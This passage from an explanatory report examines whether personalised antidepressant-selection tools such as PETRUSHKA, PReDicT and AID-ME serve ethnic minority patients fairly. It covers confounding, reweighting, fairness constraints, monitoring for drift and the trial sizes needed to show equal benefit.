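Comparing patients who got the recommended drug with those who didn't also fails if doctors chose drugs for unrecorded reasons. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well, and half of a group has severe insomnia, which lowers remission from 50% to 30% on either drug. Doctors give the recommended drug, which is sedating, to 70% of patients with insomnia and 30% of the others. Remission would be 36% in patients who got the recommended drug and 44% in those who didn't, so a harmless recommendation would seem to lower remission by 8 points. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If doctors recorded insomnia reliably except when a patient needed an interpreter, an audit that adjusted for recorded insomnia would find this false harm only in patients with limited English.

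The timing of measurements can also make results misleading. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* uses British primary care records to choose between two antidepressants by their effect on body mass index. Because some kinds of patient are weighed more often, the method weights the data to account for the chance of being measured as well as the chance of getting each drug. An audit by ethnicity would need a similar correction if one group came back for follow-up less often.

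### Reweighting a trial to match a clinic

Minority patients in a trial may differ from those at the clinic where doctors will use the model. To adjust for this, researchers can multiply each minority trial patient's weight in the analysis by the share of similar patients in the clinic's minority group, divided by their share in the trial's minority group. For example, if 40% of minority patients at the clinic are over 60, compared with 10% in the trial, researchers would multiply each older patient's weight by four (40/10) and each younger patient's by two thirds (60/90).

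This makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few people. The effective number of patients is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100²/200, or 50, so the standard error of the gain would rise from about 10 points to about 14.

If a treatment rule has to be simple, the best rule also depends on the mix of patients. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes* explains that simple rules are easy to interpret but make worse decisions for some patients. For example, a single age cut-off is a compromise between different kinds of patients, and the best cut-off depends on how many of each kind there are.

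Reweighting can't show how a treatment affects patients the trial excluded. Their share of the trial is zero, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. If a trial excluded pregnant women, giving more weight to other women of the same age would not show how the drugs work in pregnancy. Researchers can restrict their conclusion to eligible patients or assume that excluded patients respond the same way.

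Without that assumption, the gain across a whole group is very uncertain. Suppose the trial would have excluded 20% of the clinic's minority patients, and the rule's gain in the rest is exactly 2 points. If nothing is known about the excluded patients, the gain across all the minority patients could be anywhere from −18 to 22 points. In practice the excluded share may be much larger, as the comparison of STAR*D's patients with typical entry rules suggested.

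### Rules that protect the worst-served group

Developers can also build fairness into a treatment rule during training, for example by requiring it to recommend each treatment equally often in every group. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) tested this in *FairITR*, using a trial that compared four combinations of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients from richer and poorer countries. Under a similar method without the requirement, 22% of patients in one group would have needed a different recommendation to make the share recommended each treatment equal in the two groups. With the requirement, the figure was 4%, and the estimated share of patients who avoided death and dependency was no lower.

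Recommending a drug equally often to each group can be harmful when the groups need different drugs. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* that equal recommendation rates don't guarantee equal outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a case in which equal rates could leave both groups worse off. In the earlier two-drug example, the majority does better on A and the minority on B, but the best rule that recommends A equally often to both groups gives A to everyone.

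Max-min fairness instead chooses the rule with the highest value for whichever group does worst. The table applies it to the same two-drug example.

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, using group membership | 50% | 45% | 49.5% |
| Highest average, not using it | 50% | 30% | 48% |
| Max-min, not using it | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The max-min rule gives A to a random 20% of patients and B to the rest. It raises the minority's remission rate by 12 points but lowers the average by 6. A rule that used group membership would be better for both groups. Frauen and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule can use group membership and has no other restrictions, the rule with the highest average outcome also satisfies max-min fairness, because it can maximise each group's outcome separately. A protective constraint therefore matters mainly when a rule can't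 use group membership, has to be simple or must ration a scarce treatment.

Their simulated lending data show the same pattern. When the rule did not use group membership, max-min fairness raised the worse-off group's average benefit from 0.01 to 0.73 but lowered the overall average from 1.02 to 0.73. A rule that used group membership produced averages of 0.74 for the worse-off group and 1.24 overall.

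*RISE* (Tan, Seymour and colleagues, 2022) uses a sensitive characteristic to train a treatment rule but not to apply it. For each kind of patient, the rule picks the treatment with the best worst-case result across values of that characteristic. In the paper's simplest example, this raises the average outcome of vulnerable people from 2.5 to 14 and lowers the overall average from 15.5 to 13. Everyone else's average must therefore fall from 28.5 to 12, a larger loss than the vulnerable people's gain. The loss was smaller in hospital records of 6,539 patients with sepsis. Compared with the rule that had the highest average survival, RISE raised estimated survival among vulnerable patients from 87.5% to 92.3% and lowered it overall from 98.4% to 97.2%. Vulnerability there depended on test results not yet available when doctors had to decide, not on ethnicity or income.

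*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) limits the sacrifice by choosing the fairest rule from those under which no group could gain without another losing. Protecting groups can still overlook the worst-off individuals, who may belong to a group that does well on average (*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, 2024).

Nobody seems to have applied these methods to a psychiatric treatment model. With 100 minority patients, the estimated value of a treatment rule would be so imprecise that a developer might protect the wrong group.

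### Monitoring a model in use

A service that uses a treatment-selection model can keep testing it if it logs the following for every patient:

- the model's version, the patient's answers and the forecast for each drug
- the recommendation, the drug prescribed and the reason for any override
- the outcome, or the fact that nobody measured it
- the patient's ethnicity, sex and preferred language

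The first evidence available is how often doctors override the model's recommendations in each group. If doctors reject 30% of recommendations for Black patients and 15% for White patients, the model may be worse for Black patients, or doctors may be less willing to offer them the recommended drug. The reasons doctors record for each override would help to distinguish these explanations.

Without such a log, researchers may not know which patients' doctors followed the model. *A comprehensive framework for the evaluation of individual treatment rules* (Grolleau, Petit and Porcher, 2022) presents a statistical method for that situation, but the method has to infer who was treated according to the rule. A log removes the need to infer this, though doctors' reasons for overriding a recommendation can still confound the comparison. When a patient's two best forecasts are nearly equal, a service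 could avoid this confounding by choosing between the two drugs at random, with the patient's consent, and so keep collecting comparable data on both.

Drift is a change in patients, treatments or record-keeping that makes a model less accurate over time. Changes in patients' answers can show up within weeks, for example after a clinic introduces a new translation of a questionnaire, but a fall in accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose a service treats 200 minority patients a year and the model predicts that 40% will remit. The observed remission rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points after one month and 3.5 after a year, so a fall to 30% would be hard to detect at first but fairly clear by the end of the year.

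Checking more often also produces more false alarms. If nothing had changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the usual 5% level would still give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year in each group. As with a one-off audit, the service should set its limit in advance. A real fall in remission rates would not prove that the recommendations had become worse, because a shortage of follow-up appointments could lower remission rates on every drug.

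It is unclear whether any psychiatric service monitors a treatment-selection model in this way. The audits by Perlman and colleagues and by Coutts and colleagues were one-off analyses of data from completed trials.

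## Randomised trials of personalised prescribing

It is hard to tell from records whether a model helped, because doctors choose when to follow it. Researchers can avoid that problem by randomising patients to care with or without the model. Such a trial tests the combined effect of the forecasts, the doctor's response to them and the conversation with the patient. Apart from the gene-guided trials, the main examples in depression are PETRUSHKA, PReDicT and AID-ME. All three were too small to show whether minority patients benefited as much as other patients.

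### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

Ostinelli and colleagues built PETRUSHKA from English general practice records, which show how patients fare on fluoxetine in ordinary care, and randomised trials, which show how other drugs compare with fluoxetine.

The records come from QResearch, a database of over 25 million patients. More than 1.5 million had a depressive disorder, and the team used the 187,757 who were taking fluoxetine. They trained a model to predict each patient's symptoms after eight weeks from characteristics that include age, ethnicity, socioeconomic status, other illnesses and past treatment. The comparisons between drugs come from 130 double-blind trials of 16 antidepressants, with 40,013 participants. The predictors listed for those trials are age, sex and scores on the Hamilton scale, including items on insomnia, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The tool then adds two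 numbers:

predicted symptoms on drug X = predicted symptoms on fluoxetine + predicted difference between X and fluoxetine

It also predicts whether the patient will stop taking each drug. It starts from the patient's chance of stopping fluoxetine and applies each other drug's average odds ratio from the trials. Side-effect forecasts work similarly but start from paroxetine and use only trial data, because QResearch recorded side effects poorly. At most 12 of the 30 side effects had enough data for an individual forecast.

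The tool scores each drug on symptoms, stopping treatment and side effects, each counting for a third of the total. The patient's preferences determine how much each side effect counts within its third, so someone who most wants to avoid weight gain can make it count more. The doctor and patient then see the side effects of the three highest-scoring drugs and how strongly the tool recommends each one. They see a drug's name only after selecting it.

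### What ethnicity can change

If the trial comparisons use only the listed predictors, ethnicity can change a patient's forecast on every drug but not the predicted symptom difference between two drugs. The table compares Ama with an otherwise identical White woman, assuming that Black patients in the English records did worse on fluoxetine and stopped it more often. All the figures are invented, including the odds of stopping drug X, which are 1.5 times those of stopping fluoxetine.

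| Forecast at week 8 | Fluoxetine | Drug X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom score, White woman | 12 | 10 | 2 points |
| Symptom score, Ama | 14 | 12 | 2 points |
| Chance of stopping, White woman | 20% | 27% | 7 percentage points |
| Chance of stopping, Ama | 40% | 50% | 10 percentage points |

Drug X has the same advantage over fluoxetine on symptoms for both women, but its disadvantage on stopping treatment is larger for Ama. It could therefore rank below fluoxetine for Ama and above it for the other woman, although nothing in the trials suggests that it suits Black patients less. If Black patients stopped fluoxetine more often because of poor follow-up, ranking Drug X lower for Ama would be a mistake.

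Still, this design prevents some errors. Chance results in a few dozen patients can't create a false racial difference in PETRUSHKA's symptom comparisons, as they could in the six-drug model that used race as an input. Unequal prescribing in England also has little influence on those comparisons, because the trials assigned drugs at random. The design should also make the tool easier to adapt to another country. If the differences between drugs were the same there, a local service could correct the forecast for one reference drug per outcome instead of collecting data on all 16.

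The drawback is that PETRUSHKA can't learn a real ethnic difference in how well the drugs relieve symptoms. In the earlier two-drug example, it would recommend A to everyone unless age, sex or a symptom score happened to identify the minority patients who needed B. Genetic differences in drug metabolism could plausibly cause such errors, and Ostinelli and colleagues suggest adding genetic data to later versions.

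Ethnicity can also affect the symptom comparison indirectly, because the predicted difference between drugs can depend on starting severity. A group could get a different ranking of drugs if its questionnaire scores understate its severity.

The project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, included plans for external validation of the models, but Ostinelli and colleagues describe only internal validation. In cross-validation, the symptom forecasts for fluoxetine were wrong by an average of 4.56 points. That is more than twice the average benefit of an antidepressant over placebo, although an error that was the same for every drug would not change how the drugs rank on symptoms.

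### Results of the PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial that randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to a decision-support tool or usual care. By week 8, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the tool group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) under usual care (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer patients in the tool group stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

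The PETRUSHKA trial's lay summary, *End of Trial Report* (2026), says patients in the tool group were about 40% more likely to continue treatment. This confuses a lower risk of stopping with a higher chance of continuing. In the tool group, 83% of patients continued, compared with 73% in the comparison group, so they were about 14% more likely to continue.

The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Depression scores did not differ significantly at week 8. At week 24, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with the tool and 9.2 without it, but these figures come from 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which could have affected their answers. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026), assessors who did not know which group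 patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at week 8 or week 24.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from personalisation. Psychiatric News Alert reports that 81% of patients in the tool group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of those in usual care received sertraline. The tool may have matched patients to drugs well, or those three drugs may be easier to tolerate than sertraline. A trial could separate these explanations by giving everyone in a third group the single drug that is best overall, the comparison recommended in the previous section.

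Asking patients about side effects may also have helped. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, the lead investigator accepts that the trial can't separate the effects of better drug matching and shared decision-making. If the benefit comes from the conversation, minority patients who share no language with their doctor might gain less, however accurate the tool's predictions are. The tool is available in English and Brazilian Portuguese, so a Bengali speaker in London might need an interpreter to use it.

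### Primary care, psychiatrists and countries

Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the tool had a clear benefit in primary care, where 16% of patients (36 of 226) stopped their drug with it, compared with 28% (66 of 234) without it. Among patients treated by psychiatrists, the difference was not significant. Both the investigators and an accompanying editorial suggest that the tool helps psychiatrists less because they have more experience.

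That explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few patients. Subtracting the primary care figures from the trial's totals leaves only 33 people treated by psychiatrists. Five of the 15 in the tool group stopped their drug, as did three of the 18 in usual care. The interval for the difference in stopping rates runs from about 13 percentage points lower with the tool to 46 points higher, so the tool could work as well for psychiatrists as for family doctors, or it could lead many more patients to stop their drug.

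The comparison between countries has the same weakness. Psychiatric News Alert reports better results in Brazil and the UK than in Canada, without giving figures. The Canadian patients were in a psychiatric setting, so this comparison probably overlaps heavily with the one between psychiatrists and family doctors.

The Brazilian result is still encouraging because the forecasts for fluoxetine came from English patients. The investigators suggest using the tool in low- and middle-income countries, but a trial that included Brazil can't show how the tool would perform in a Kenyan health centre with only one or two antidepressants. Cipriani is more cautious in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, where he warns against automatically trusting a model's predictions for people unlike those whose data went into it.

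### A tenth of the patients

Neither the trial's abstract nor its lay summary gives results by ethnic group, and the number of patients would limit what such an analysis could establish. A group that made up a tenth of the 493 patients analysed would have about 49 members, or roughly 25 in each arm. If 17% of them stopped their drug with the tool and 27% without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a 33-point benefit to a 13-point harm.

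If the tool did nothing for this group but cut the stopping rate by 10 percentage points in everyone else, the trial would have only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference in benefit between the two groups. A non-significant result would therefore be the most likely outcome whether or not the tool was fair.

The symptom results would be even less informative. If the group had the same rate of missing data as other patients, about 26 members would have a PHQ-9 score at week 24. The interval for the tool's effect would extend 4.6 points either side of the estimate, more than twice the 1.9-point adjusted benefit in the whole trial. If members missed follow-up more often, even fewer would have scores, and those who returned might not be typical of the group.

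### PReDicT

PReDicT tested a tool that predicted after a week of treatment whether a drug would work, rather than choosing the first drug. Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues randomised 913 patients in five European countries (*The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, 2021). Before treatment and again a week later, patients filled in a symptom questionnaire and named the emotions in photographs of faces. If the algorithm predicted that a patient would not respond, the doctor received advice to raise the dose, switch drugs or add another.

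By week 8, 55.9% of patients in the algorithm group had responded, compared with 51.8% in usual care. The difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.18, interval 0.89 to 1.56). Anxiety fell slightly more in the algorithm group, and daily functioning was better at week 24 but not at week 48. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* found nearly identical gains in health-related quality of life in the two groups.

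The weak result is unsurprising, because the algorithm's predictions were correct only 57.5% of the time. Doctors also changed treatment for only 65% of the patients predicted not to respond, mostly by adjusting the dose.

About 90% of the patients whose ethnicity was recorded were White, and 89 belonged to ethnic minorities. The team could not record ethnicity in France because of a local ethical requirement, so nobody could audit the French results by ethnicity. Browning and colleagues do not break down their main results by ethnicity for the other countries. Even if they did, 89 patients would be too few to estimate the algorithm's effect precisely, because the confidence interval would extend at least 21 percentage points either side of the estimate.

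The average gain of 4 points doesn't rule out a 10-point loss in a tenth of patients, although there is no evidence that this happened. The developers also retrained the algorithm on 67 of the trial's patients. If a tenth of them were from minorities, the retraining data included about seven minority patients.

The face test could introduce cultural bias, since people may differ in how they read expressions or understand the words for emotions. The algorithm uses the change in a patient's performance over a week, so a constant difference between groups would cancel out, but a difference in how quickly they improve with practice would remain.

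### AID-ME

AID-ME is closer to PETRUSHKA because its tool ranks drugs at the start of treatment. Its model, a successor to Perlman and colleagues' six-drug model, uses data on 9,042 patients to predict the chance of remission on eight antidepressants and two combinations. The software also tracks symptoms and takes doctors through Canadian treatment guidelines.

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) randomised 47 clinicians, not individual patients, at nine sites in Canada and the United States. Clinicians in the control group received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results, but not the AI software. Among the patients analysed, 12 of 42 (28.6%) in the software group reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group (P = 0.01).

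This difference is large in large part because nobody in the control group remitted. Benrimoh and colleagues say they would have expected about 10% of that group, or two people, to do so. If they had, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The trial also ended early for lack of money, and clinicians knew which group they were in when they recruited patients. Those with the software enrolled 53 people and the others 21, so the two sets of patients may have differed in ways that the trial did not measure. Many of the researchers worked for or owned shares in the company that made the software.

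Even if the benefit is real, the model's forecasts may not have caused it. The model tended to rank escitalopram first, so many patients would have had the same top recommendation. Closer monitoring and the step-by-step guidelines could explain the improvement instead. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* describes PETRUSHKA as the first mental health prediction tool shown to be effective. AID-ME had reported a positive main result about six months earlier, but PETRUSHKA's result is much more reliable.

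Of the 58 AID-ME patients whose race was recorded, 15 were not White, including ten in the software group. The researchers combined all 15 into one category to protect confidentiality, which is reasonable in a small trial but prevents outsiders from checking results for any particular group.

| Trial | What the tool did | Main result, with and without the tool | Minority patients | Margin of error for the effect in that group |
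|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReDicT | Predicted response after one week | Response: 55.9% and 51.8% | 89 | At least 21 points |
| AID-ME | Ranked ten treatments | Remission: 28.6% and 0% | 15 | About 40 points |
| PETRUSHKA | Ranked drugs by forecasts and preferences | Stopped drug: 17% and 27% | 49, if a tenth of the sample | About 23 points |

A newer tool has not yet been tested in a randomised trial. Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Precision medicine for depression*, used data from the PRIME Care trial of American veterans to identify patients who should change treatment after four weeks. The tool would recommend considering a change for 77% of those who had not yet responded. Some of these patients were unlikely to respond by week 12, with predicted chances as low as 11%, but the analysis does not show that changing treatment would have helped them. Mulsant and colleagues say the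 tool needs testing in independent samples before a trial.

### What it would take to show equal benefit

A trial can test whether a tool helps a minority group, whether it helps that group less than others, or whether any shortfall is small enough to accept. These tests need very different numbers of patients. The table shows the total number of participants each needs for an 80% chance of a clear answer, assuming that the tool cuts the proportion of majority patients who stop treatment from 27% to 17%, as in PETRUSHKA.

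| What the trial should establish | Minority makes up 10% of participants | Minority makes up half |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works in the minority, where it also cuts stopping from 27% to 17% | 5,300 | 1,060 |
| The minority benefits less, when in truth it does not benefit at all | 6,800 | 2,300 |
| The minority's benefit is at most 5 points smaller, when in truth it is equal | 23,600 | 8,500 |

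The first question, whether the tool works for the minority group, needs the fewest participants. Researchers could answer it with about 530 patients from that group alone, roughly the size of the whole PETRUSHKA trial. If the tool worked for them, doctors would have good reason to offer it to them, even without knowing whether other patients benefit slightly more. Showing that the groups benefit almost equally would take far more participants, equivalent to about 48 trials the size of PETRUSHKA if the minority group made up a tenth of the participants.

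Researchers also have to define equal benefit before they see the results. Suppose 27% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients stop their drug under usual care, and the tool multiplies both risks by 0.62. The rates fall to 17% and 25%. The relative reduction is the same in both groups, but the absolute reduction is 10 points for majority patients and 15 for minority patients, so the gap between them shrinks from 13 points to 8. Researchers who tested only for equal relative risks would report no difference and miss that the tool had reduced an inequality.

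A trial would need fewer patients if it measured symptom scores instead of a yes-or-no outcome. If scores varied as much as in PETRUSHKA, about 1,100 patients, half of them from the minority, would be enough to detect a 2-point difference in benefit between the groups. If only half of participants completed follow-up, as in PETRUSHKA, the trial would have to recruit more than twice that number. Using average scores also helps because, if one group's scores are too low by a constant amount, the error cancels out when researchers compare the two arms.

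A larger trial would also need to test which part of the tool helps each group. Cipriani told HCPLive that separating the effects of the algorithm and the conversation would take a much larger sample and a different design, such as a factorial trial. A quarter of patients would get only the algorithm's ranking, a quarter only a structured discussion of side effects, a quarter both and a quarter neither. If minority patients gained less from the discussion but just as much from the ranking, improving interpreting would be more sensible than retraining the model.

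Trials of this size may be feasible in a country with good electronic records. Stopping an antidepressant shows up in prescribing data, so researchers could randomise patients at ordinary general practices and count outcomes without asking anyone to return for an assessment. PETRUSHKA's fluoxetine forecasts used data on 187,757 patients from one such database, which also records ethnicity. Prescriptions don't prove that patients took their tablets or show whether they felt better. Researchers could collect that information from a smaller sample, recruited mainly from minority groups and interviewed in their preferred languages.
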